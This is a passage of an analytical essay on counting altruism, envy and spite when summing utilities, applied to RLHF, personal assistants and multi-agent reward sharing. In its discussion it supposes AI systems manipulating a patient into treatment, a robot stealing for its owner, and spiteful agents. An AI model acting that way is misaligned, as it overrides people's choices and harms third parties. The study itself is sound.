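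Kind preferences are just as mixed. If Alice invites Bob to dinner, she may want his company and also want him not to be alone. Ng concedes that feelings and pure concern usually go together, especially in parents. If the planner can't tell how much of each friend's 0.2 is feeling, Grace's weight could be anything from 1 to 2.8. If half of each 0.2 is feeling, her weight is 1.9.

Dworkin concludes that where prejudice against a minority is widespread, no utilitarian argument for disadvantaging that minority can be fair. This seems a sensible precaution, but a similar rule for affection would exclude most of what people want for their families, so the planner would probably have to rely on a rough estimate in that case.

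### A toy that everybody wants

Leaving out concern for others can also lead a planner to reject something that everyone wants. In *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications*, Hänni describes two parents considering splitting the cost of an expensive toy for their child. Each parent cares about the child as much as about themselves, but the parents don't care about each other, and the child is selfish.

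| | Change in private utility | Change in total utility |
|---|---|---|
| First parent | −9 | +1 |
| Second parent | −9 | +1 |
| Child | +10 | +10 |
| Sum | −8 | +12 |

All three favour the toy, but it lowers the sum of their private utilities by 8. A planner who maximises that sum would have to overrule a unanimous family.

The conflict arises because each parent compares the child's gain of 10 with their own loss of 9 and ignores the other parent's loss. If each gave the other's private utility a weight of more than 1/9, both would refuse. A single parent who had to bear the whole loss of 18 would also refuse. Hänni notes that if nobody cares about anyone else more than about themselves, a change that everyone agrees to can lower the sum only if at least two people lose privately. If only one person loses and still agrees, the others together must gain at least as much as that person loses.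 The conflict also can't arise if one of the people affected cares about all of them equally, including themselves.

The child is in the same position as Grace, with a weight of 3 in the sum of total utilities, compared with 1 for each parent. A planner could try to correct this by giving the child's total utility a smaller weight than the parents'. This works in Ng's example, where counting Bob's total utility at half the weight of Alice's gives both private utilities a weight of 1. But here the child's total utility would need a weight of −1. The Pareto principle rules this out because it requires each person's utility to count positively, as Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980) explain in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*.

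A planner who wants equal weights therefore can't always respect unanimous choices. That is a serious problem if the sum is meant for deciding what people may do, because nobody has a complaint if the parents buy the toy. It matters less if the sum only measures how well people are doing. The parents can want to buy the toy even if it will make their own lives worse by more than it improves the child's.

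### Which theories of well-being have this problem?

If well-being is happiness, pure concern doesn't count, because a wish that changes nobody's feelings doesn't affect anyone's happiness. Harsanyi objects that this theory rules out truly altruistic actions, since it implies that we do everything for our own happiness. This is a good objection to using happiness to explain what people do, but Ng uses it only to measure how well their lives go, and the person who presses the Devil's second button chooses to be less happy. The regress can still return if Alice's happiness depends on Bob's and his on hers.

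The problem is most serious if well-being consists in getting what one wants, because a wish for someone else's good is a want like any other. Harsanyi counts only the preferences that people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, but a mother who knew them would still want her daughter to do well. He also discusses a proposal from Derek Parfit, James Griffin and Tim Scanlon to count only desires about things that significantly affect a person's own life. On Harsanyi's reading, these things include the well-being of family and close friends, so the proposal wouldn't reduce Grace's weight. A desire theory would have to exclude all desires for other people's good to do that, and it would then need a way to distinguish them from other desires.

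Other theories hold that certain things make a life better whether or not the person wants them. Harsanyi's expanded version of Parfit's list of such things includes health, knowledge, friendship and being a good parent, though Harsanyi thinks these are good for us only because we want them. Friendship can be good for Alice regardless of how well her friend is doing, so including it need not count the friend's welfare twice. Including good parenting might count the child's welfare twice, depending on what good parenting requires. If it requires only love and effort, the child's welfare counts once. If the child also has to thrive, some of the child's welfare counts again as the parent's, which gives a child with parents more weight than an orphan.

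## What should an AI count as the good of people who care about each other?

An AI system that serves several people has to combine what they want. It can count only how well each person does, or it can count everything they prefer, including what they prefer for one another. The choice matters even for a couple like Joan and Dan, who ended up in a French restaurant because each thought the other wanted it, although both would rather have had Thai food. An assistant that asked where each preferred to go would have booked the French restaurant, whereas asking what each felt like eating would have led it to book a Thai one.

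*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own welfare, from all-things-considered preferences, which also include social and moral considerations. The two correspond roughly to private and total utility. A third term, elicited preferences, covers whatever a developer collects when training an AI to act as people want. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The answers show what users would enjoy, but some of those users might still oppose such a chatbot once they thought about the stories' authors.

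Researchers who want an AI to add up people's utilities usually appeal to a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. If the people and the AI all choose consistently between gambles and agree on how likely each outcome is, and the AI prefers whatever all the people prefer, then it must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of their utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the theorem applies most naturally to welfare preferences. But when people agree in practice, they usually agree on what they prefer all things considered, which may differ from their welfare preferences. The two parents, for example, both wanted to buy their child an expensive toy, and an AI that added up welfare preferences would have overruled them.

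### What does human feedback measure?

Chatbot developers mostly collect preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on what this process does when annotators disagree. In an idealised case with unlimited data, the reward model ranks responses by how often a random annotator would prefer them to a random alternative. This is a version of the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

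Halpern and colleagues define welfare as the average of the annotators' rewards, but a reward here is only a number used to explain an annotator's choices. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, annotators typically judge whether a response meets a standard such as helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness. An annotator can mark a recipe as helpful even if she hates the dish and knows nobody who would cook it. Her choice then reflects neither a welfare preference nor a view about what would be best overall.

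Comparisons also don't reliably show how strongly people feel. If each annotator makes only one, a group that is indifferent between two responses can look the same as a group split evenly between people with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to tell such groups apart under some conditions. Even two comparisons wouldn't show whether an annotator wanted something for herself or for a friend, so the developer would have to ask about each separately.

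The word "welfare" can be misleading here. In one dataset used in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), participants decided which patient should get a kidney. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate each participant's preferences from these decisions and measure the participant's welfare by how well an AI's choices fit those preferences, compared with choosing at random. But the participants don't receive the kidneys. Their "welfare" rises when the AI agrees with them about who should get one, and the patients' own welfare counts only as far as the participants care about it. Adding up private utilities would instead count the patients' welfare and ignore the participants' views.

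Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove, for a simple model of preferences, that an AI trained on everyone's pooled choices has the same average effect as one that answers each question by picking an annotator at random and copying that person's choice. In Dworkin's example of the town pool, 20 admirers who never swim joined 40 swimmers against 50 theatregoers. Such an AI would recommend the pool 55% of the time with the admirers included and 44% of the time without them.

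### Five siblings

Suppose an AI could learn everyone's preferences perfectly. It would still have to decide what to do about people who care more than others. An example from discussions of AI alignment has five siblings, Primus, Secundus, Tertius, Quartus and Quintus, who all care about one another's total utility. Each gives each of the others a weight of 0.1, except Primus, who gives them 0.2. Solving the equations gives Secundus a total utility of

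U₂ = 1.085v₂ + 0.161v₁ + 0.176(v₃ + v₄ + v₅)

where v₁ is Primus's private utility. Secundus therefore cares less about Primus than about any of the others, and so do Tertius, Quartus and Quintus. The sibling who cares most gets the least concern in return.

The difference comes from indirect concern. Secundus gives Tertius and Primus a direct weight of 0.1 each. He also cares about Tertius through Primus, which adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and through Quartus and Quintus, which adds 0.01 each, for a total of 0.14. The three indirect routes to Primus add only 0.01 each, for a total of 0.13. Longer routes raise the totals to 0.176 for Tertius and 0.161 for Primus.

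One reply is that Primus should get less, because he benefits more when the AI helps the others. If each sibling has a private utility of 1, Primus's total utility is 2.42 and everyone else's is 1.77. This is a good reply if his concern for them is a feeling, since he is then happier than they are. It is weaker if he wishes them well but gets no happiness from their success, because his life is then the same as theirs even though his total utility is higher.

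One proposed repair limits each sibling's concern to the others' personal preferences. Secundus's total utility becomes v₂ + 0.1(v₁ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅), so he cares about all four equally. The objection is that caring about someone includes caring about the people they care about. Alice did this when she paid for Carol's school trip for Bob's sake, and the repair would stop her from doing it. The family also doesn't need the repair to avoid a regress, because the original equations already have exactly one solution.

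The repair also doesn't solve the AI's problem. It makes the siblings care about Primus as much as about one another, but he still counts for less when an AI adds up their total utilities. His welfare has a weight of 1 in his own total utility and 0.1 in each of the other four's, which makes 1.4. The welfare of each of the others has a weight of 1 in his own total utility, 0.2 in Primus's and 0.1 in each of the remaining three's, which makes 1.5.

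| What the siblings care about | Secundus's weight on Primus | Secundus's weight on Tertius | Primus's weight in the sum | Each other sibling's weight in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One another's total utility | 0.161 | 0.176 | 1.77 | 1.94 |
| One another's private utility | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The effect is modest, but Primus gets less than the others only because he is more generous. If private utility is the logarithm of what a person has, an AI that divides five loaves to maximise the sum in the second row gives him 0.95 loaves and each of the others 1.01.

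An AI could correct for this by giving Primus's total utility more weight than the others'. In the second row, counting it 1.125 times makes all five private utilities count equally. When people care about total utilities, as in the first row, each person's weight should be one minus the sum of the weights that others put on them, which gives 0.6 for Primus and 0.5 for each of the others. These weights are positive, so the AI would still follow any unanimous preference, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. The same correction failed for the child with the expensive toy, who would have needed a negative weight.

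### Leaving out malice and envy

Ill will can distort the sum far more than Primus's generosity does. Suppose a hundred selfish people share an AI with one person who gives each of them a weight of −1. In the sum of total utilities, his −1 cancels the weight of 1 that each of them gives themselves, so the AI serves only him.

Stuart Russell's 2019 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, propose machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which they learn mainly from people's behaviour. He lists people's nastiness as one difficulty, and his answer is to "zero out" preferences for others to do badly, such as sadism, pride and envy. This restores the hundred people's weights to one each. Like Harsanyi's early position, it keeps goodwill, so Primus still counts for 1.4.

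Russell suggested a different kind of limit in a reply published in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, in the magazine Noema. If someone's deeply held religious belief requires killing you, Russell wrote, your right to life wins every time, which puts an upper bound on the weight of such beliefs. Bounding each person's hostility would not be enough by itself, because small weights add up, as they did when nine neighbours disliked Grace.

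Giving envy no weight is harder to defend than ignoring sadism. A worker who opposes a large bonus for his boss may be envious, or he may think the bonus is unfair. He votes the same way in either case, so an AI that learns from behaviour could easily mistake a complaint about justice for envy and discard it. An AI that gives envy no weight would also ignore any suffering that envy causes, like that of Grace's resentful neighbours.

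Which weights the AI sets to zero also matters. The Alice who bought Bob beer had a weight of −¼ on his daughter Carol's total utility, although she had nothing against Carol. If an AI set that weight to zero, it would conclude that Alice cared about Carol through Bob, and would spend Alice's money on the school trip instead of the beer.

Applying the rule to private utilities avoids that mistake but leads to another. The Alice who disliked Bob wished his rival Dave well only because Dave's success annoyed Bob. The AI would remove her ill will towards Bob and keep the goodwill towards Dave that came from it. To apply Russell's rule correctly, it would have to know why Alice gives each person the weight she does.

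The rule also conflicts with unanimity. An AI that followed it would refuse to help the two spiteful people in Bergstrom's example throw away most of their property, even though both wanted to. Most people would probably see that refusal as an advantage of the rule.

Developers can also apply the idea to training data. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests filtering out human feedback that could select for spite, so that the AI doesn't become spiteful itself. Other agents might exploit a less spiteful AI more easily, though the Center doesn't currently think this makes reducing spite harmful overall.

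### When it pays to hide concern

If an AI gives altruists less, they have a reason to seem selfish. Suppose Alice is selfish, Bob cares about her as much as about himself, and the AI scales each person's weights to add up to one before summing them. Alice gives herself a weight of 1, and Bob gives each of them ½. Alice's total is 1½ and Bob's is ½, so the AI favours Alice by three to one, although Bob wanted it to treat them equally. He could have got equal treatment by pretending to care only about himself.

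Primus has a similar incentive. If his siblings care about private utilities and he tells the AI that he doesn't care about any of them, he still counts for 1.4, while they fall from 1.5 to 1.3. He could do even better by claiming to hate each of them with a weight of −1.02. They would then count for 0.28 each, a fifth of his 1.4, so the AI would rank outcomes exactly as he does. Russell's rule would prevent the lie about hatred but not the one about indifference.

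Primus can also have an incentive to exaggerate how much he loves his siblings. If the same AI serves strangers, exaggerating can get his siblings more at the strangers' expense. A parent who claimed a weight of 5 on her child would raise the child's weight in the sum to 6, while an orphan's weight would stay at 1.

An AI that learns from behaviour is harder to lie to, but this may make matters worse. To convince it that he doesn't care about his siblings, Primus has to stop helping them, at least where it can observe him. People might also try to care less, or raise their children to care less. Someone who thinks the original equations describe the siblings correctly could reply that bad incentives are a separate problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related distinction between the rule an AI uses to combine preferences and the standard by which we judge the result. On that view, the AI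 might have to ignore some of what the siblings want because counting it would teach them to be selfish.

Adding up private utilities removes the reward for hiding concern for others. If everyone hid their concern completely, a sum of total utilities would give the same result as a sum of private ones. People could still disguise concern as a personal interest, for instance by saying they need a tutor for their son because his bad marks keep them awake. They could also exaggerate how much they want things for themselves, as they can under any sum of reported utilities.

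Wojtowicz and colleagues describe rules under which nobody gains by lying. Under the simplest, the AI picks a person at random and does what that person says they want. A lie can't change who gets picked, and if the AI picks the liar, it acts on his lie instead of what he really wants. The drawback is that several people's slight preference can override one person's strong preference. Suppose a change would take 9 units of private utility from Primus and give 1 to each of his four siblings. If the siblings were all slightly in favour, even after taking his loss into account, the AI would make the change 80% of the time.

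Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare. If the AI measured welfare by total utility, this guarantee would protect altruists less than other people. If Primus puts a weight of 0.2 on each other person's private utility and everyone else puts a weight of 0.1, the AI could take up to 0.8 units from Primus to give each of the other four people one unit without lowering his total utility. It could take only 0.4 units from Secundus to do the same.

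Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have people negotiate standards for each kind of AI than have an AI add up their preferences. Altruists can do badly in negotiations too. John Nash's bargaining rule chooses the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with having no deal. If two selfish people have £100 to share and get nothing unless they agree, each gets £50. Suppose instead that Bob is selfish but Alice gives his money half the weight of her own. If she receives x pounds, her total utility is x + ½(100 − x) = 50 + ½x, and Bob's is 100 − x. The product is largest when x is zero, so Bob gets everything. This happens because Alice's total utility is at least 50 however they divide the money, and the rule counts that 50 as a gain for her even if she receives no money.

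Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also discuss a stricter test, under which developers must be able to justify an AI's standards to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The test doesn't determine what Alice should get, but under it she could reasonably reject that division because her kindness is the only reason she gets less.

### An assistant with one owner

A personal assistant raises the different problem of how much to favor its owner. Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* imagines a woman named Harriet and her robot, Robbie. If Robbie considers only Harriet's preferences and she doesn't care about anyone else, it may steal for her or push to the front of queues. Russell thinks Robbie still needs some loyalty to Harriet, because nobody would buy a robot that cared about everyone equally. Robin Hanson objects in a review, *Russell’s Human Compatible*, that giving Harriet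 any extra weight could lead Robbie to steal for her. He adds that if nearly everyone had such a robot, the robots could police one another.

Suppose Harriet loves her son. If her robot, Robbie, served only her private utility, he might spend her son's school fees on her holiday. Robbie should therefore follow her total utility, at least when he decides how to use what belongs to her. If she gives her son a weight of 0.5, and the law also requires Robbie to give everyone but his owner a direct weight of 0.2, her son counts for 0.7 and the neighbour's son for 0.2. That seems acceptable when Robbie decides whose homework to help with, since Harriet could make the same choice herself. The same weights would be unfair in an AI that allocates hospital beds, because Harriet's love for her son doesn't give him a stronger claim to a bed.

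Even an assistant with only one owner has reasons not to follow total utility blindly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that oppressive social norms can shape people's preferences about others. Harriet may put her son first because she loves him, or because her family taught her that her own wishes don't matter. In the second case, an assistant that did everything she asked would help keep her in that position.

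An assistant that corrected Harriet's preferences for her own good could be worse. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, objects to Russell's approach on Kantian grounds. Wright argues that people can have moral reasons to help others, and that an AI that treats everything we do as an attempt to satisfy preferences fails to respect our capacity to act on such reasons. In Wright's example, a patient refuses a treatment he needs because he is afraid of the pain. An AI that aimed to satisfy his preferences might decide that he really wanted the treatment and manipulate him into having it. Similarly, an assistant might decide that Harriet would be happier if she did less for her son, and begin to steer her away from him. It would do better to tell her what she gives up by helping him and let her decide.

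## What happens when AI agents are built to care about each other?

Most AI agents that are built to care about each other avoid an infinite regress, because designers add only the others' private rewards to each agent's objective. A reward is the number that training teaches an agent to increase, so it serves as the agent's private utility. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) models each agent's objective as its own reward plus a weight times the average reward of the others. No agent's objective contains another's whole objective, so there is no loop, however large the weights are.

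Pant and Yu (2025), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, use the same form for firms that both cooperate and compete. A firm's weight on another's payoff is the share of its important goals that depend on the other. Suppose 60% of an app developer's goals depend entirely on one phone platform, and the other 40% depend on a service that the platform and one rival provide equally well. The developer's weight on the platform's payoff is 0.6 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.8. Pant and Yu stress that this weight reflects self-interest, not altruism, but the equations are the same as those for altruism.

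Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, borrow from the theory of kin selection. A robot gives up some progress on its own task if the benefit to another robot, multiplied by a weight, is at least as large as the progress it loses. The weight is the importance of the other's task divided by the importance of its own. When two simulated robots have to swap places, the less important one backs up to make room. If its task is half as important, it gives the other a weight of 2 and gets a weight of ½. The two weights always multiply to 1. This causes no problem here, but if each robot applied its weight to the other's whole objective, the equations would have no definite solution.

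*Empathic Autonomous Agents* (Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, 2019) made an earlier proposal. In its example, two vehicles meet at a bottleneck, and the slow one takes twice as long to get through as the fast one. Going first is worth 1 to either vehicle. Waiting is worth 0.9 to the slow vehicle and 0.8 to the fast one, which would have to wait longer. The vehicles multiply their two values for each outcome and choose the one with the larger product, so the slow vehicle waits. If the products are equal, both vehicles choose the option that comes first in a fixed order, because otherwise they might choose differently and crash.

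### When an agent has to guess

An agent often can't observe another's reward, so it has to use an estimate. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), an AI estimates how well off other people will be once it has finished its task, and multiplies each estimate by a "caring coefficient". In one example, Alice loses 20 points of reward whenever someone walks on her flowers, and walkers lose 1 point for each step they take. If Alice's coefficient is 0, the AI takes a short cut through her garden. If it is 1, the AI walks round. If it is 10, the AI gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces another person, Bob, to walk round too.

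Alice's estimated well-being could include her concern for Bob, or even for the AI, without causing a regress, because the AI treats other people's behaviour as fixed and its estimate of her well-being doesn't change when its own objective does.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), each agent sees what the others observe and do, but not their rewards, so it estimates those by applying a model of its own reward to their situation. The estimate can be wrong if the others want different things, because it reflects what the agent would want in their place. People in the Cologne experiment similarly assumed that others were as patient as themselves. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) trains an agent to give others as many choices as possible, which avoids guessing what they want, though more choices don't always mean more reward.

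A loop can appear if an agent assumes that another's full objective is the same as its own. *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) proposes giving chatbots a drive to maximise the other party's reward, which the paper calls kindness. The chatbot assumes that a person's reward function is the same as its own. It answers the person, writes the person's next message itself, and learns from the reward it would have received in the person's place. If its own reward function includes kindness, it must assume that the person is kind to it too, and so on, but Hewson's algorithm stops after one exchange.

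If the weights are fixed, the chatbot would rank outcomes for itself and the person the same way even if it wrongly assumed that the person cares about it. A more serious problem, which Hewson acknowledges, is that people don't want the same things as the chatbot. The drive also covers only the person in the conversation, who may ask for something that harms somebody else. Hewson doesn't test the proposal.

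### Sharing rewards in practice

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how much agents must care about each other before they stop ruining a shared resource. Seven agents pick apples, each worth a reward of 1. Apples grow back faster when more are left, but a patch picked bare never recovers. The researchers first trained the agents only on their own rewards, and the agents stripped the patches. The researchers then made the agents share more and more of their rewards.

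When each agent valued another's apple at a third of its own, the group picked 295 apples on average over five training runs. At two fifths, it picked 540, and raising the value further didn't help. In a second game, somebody has to clean a river before apples will grow. The group did best when each agent valued another's apple at half its own. One agent then cleaned full-time, picking no apples and receiving only its share of the reward from the others'. In a third game, sharing rewards didn't help, because cooperating was already best for selfish agents.

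However, caring about each other didn't lead the agents to coordinate. When the seven apple-pickers shared their rewards equally, they would all have earned more if six of them had stood in an empty corner and left the picking to one well-trained agent.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports that agents in a similar river game contributed more as their selfishness fell. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) likewise reports that cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma rose sharply once the weight agents placed on each other passed a threshold, as theory predicts for human altruists.

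Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested shared rewards on language models. In each round of their game, two copies of a small model divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and the players must ask each other who values the coins more. They do best when that player takes all ten coins, which earns them an average of 50 per round. If both demand all the coins, each gets five coins and they average 27.5.

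| Training | Against its own kind | Against a selfish player | What the selfish player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Help that depends on how the agent has fared | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Models trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated almost perfectly, but a selfish player could exploit them, as Bernheim and Stark would have predicted. The third method, Advantage Alignment, encourages an agent to help the other player when the agent has recently done well, and to do the opposite when it has done badly. In effect, the caring weight changes with how the agent is treated. This gives the agent some protection from exploitation but gives up some of the gains from cooperation. The method is also less reliable, since two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents.

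### Two cars that care about each other

Geary and Gouk (2020) used nested concern in *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*. One car is stuck behind a stopped vehicle and is trying to change lanes, while a second car in the next lane is trying to keep going. Going first is worth 1 to either car, and giving way is worth 0. Each car puts a weight between 0 and 1 on the other's reward and the rest on its own. If both weights are 1, each car gives way and neither gets where it is going.

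In the nested version, each car puts its weight on the other's whole objective. The equations can be solved unless both weights are 1, a case that a later paper, *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020), rules out. Suppose both weights are 0.6. Without nesting, each car gives a weight of 0.4 to its own reward and 0.6 to the other's, so both give way. With nesting, the other car's own reward makes up only 0.4 of its objective, so the relative weights become 0.4 for a car's own reward and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the other's, and both go. This happens because each car's weights must add up to 1, the same convention that made a husband yield more to a selfish wife than to a loving one.

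Geary and Gouk calculate that nesting reduces the share of pairs in conflict from 50% to 39% if the weights are drawn at random. In a simulation with 25 combinations of weights, conflicts fell from 13 to 9.

Nesting could cause more accidents even though it causes fewer conflicts, because two cars that both go may crash, while two that both give way only lose time. When the cars have equal stakes, the nested formula never makes both give way, so in every remaining conflict both try to go first. Such conflicts rise from 25% of pairs to 39%.

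### Three agents near the limit

Suppose one agent writes a program, a second tests it and a third writes the manual. Each has a private reward of 10 and gives the same weight to each other agent's whole objective. The equations are coherent as long as that weight is below ½. The last column shows how many rounds of adjustment it takes to shrink an error in the totals to 1% of its original size.

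| Weight on each of the others | Each agent's total | Value of another's private reward, relative to its own | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.33 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 0.67 | 21 |
| 0.49 | 500 | 0.96 | 228 |
| 0.5 | no solution | – | – |

Near the limit, the agents would probably find it hard to learn. At a weight of 0.49, an extra unit of private reward for the programmer adds 17.1 to its own total and 16.4 to each of the others'. The tester's total then changes mostly because of things the tester didn't do. Dividing all the totals by a constant shrinks them but still leaves the three agents with almost the same reward. Willis and colleagues found something similar with raw rewards, where agents that cared just enough to cooperate did better than agents that shared everything equally. They suggest that a larger stake in its own reward may help an agent learn which of its actions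 led to that reward.

Adding a fourth agent while keeping the weights at 0.4 would take the group past the limit, as with the family of three. If the developers updated the totals round by round, the totals would grow without end. If they used the algebraic solution, any extra private reward would lower every agent's total, so all four agents would learn in training to do their jobs as badly as possible.

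These predictions come from the equations, and none of the studies described here has observed them. The training experiments used raw rewards or estimates of them, and Geary and Gouk's cars calculate the solution from known weights without learning. One training run in the river game became unstable when the agents kept very little of their own reward, but a regress can't have been the cause because that game has no loop.

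### When a person and an assistant both defer

Suppose Harriet asks her robot, Robbie, to book a hotel. Robbie wants only what Harriet wants, and Harriet wants whatever suits Robbie. They are in the same position as the two lovers who cared only about each other's total utility, so nothing determines which hotel he should book. This is an inference from the equations, and no study described here has tested it.

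Even a very small private preference can determine how both Harriet and Robbie rank the hotels. If Harriet puts 1% of her weight on her own comfort and 99% on Robbie's objective, while he still wants only what she wants, both will rank the hotels entirely by her comfort. But if Harriet has no preference of her own and training has left Robbie with a 1% preference for a certain hotel chain, both will rank the hotels entirely by that preference. If each has a 1% preference, the two count almost equally. A small bias in Robbie could therefore determine every decision if Harriet defers to him, even though it would hardly matter if she knew what she wanted.

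Kampik and colleagues' fixed order would at least ensure that Harriet and Robbie agree on a hotel, but the choice would be arbitrary. Robbie would do better to ask Harriet what she would like if his wishes didn't matter. The same question would have led Joan and Dan to choose the Thai restaurant.

### Spiteful agents

The Center on Long-Term Risk calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, if every agent has a weight of −1, the agents' objectives always sum to zero, so no agreement can benefit them all. If two agents instead put a weight of −1 on each other's whole objective, the equations have no solution unless their private rewards are equal.

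The Center worries mainly that spite makes destructive conflict more likely, because a spiteful agent minds its own losses less when its opponent loses too. Suppose two AIs can divide 100 units peacefully, or fight and expect 40 each. Selfish AIs will both accept any division that gives each at least 40. If each puts a weight of −½ on the other's reward, each insists on at least 46.7, so the range of divisions both will accept is much narrower. At −1, they will accept only an equal split, and even that is no better to them than fighting.

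Training could produce spite in several ways. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, lowering a rival's score helps an agent as much as raising its own. An agent may also copy people who retaliate even when retaliating doesn't benefit them, or gain from a spiteful reputation because others give in to its threats. Agents might also learn to cooperate under a threat of endless punishment. If nobody cheats, no agent ever carries out the threat, so training never corrects an agent that would punish too harshly.

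The Center suggests judging agents by their own scores instead of their rank, and replacing zero-sum games. It still wants agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, so developers need a way to tell punishment from spite. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor plans tests for properties that make AI systems prone to conflict.

Villin and Dimitrakakis propose measuring spite by watching the same agent in different groups. In a single group, an agent that gets in another's way may dislike it or may just want something nearby, and seeing the agent with other companions helps to separate the two explanations. The distinction also matters when building a kinder agent from such observations. Villin and Dimitrakakis found that an agent designed to be altruistic could work against the others if its designers had confused what those others wanted with how they felt about each other.
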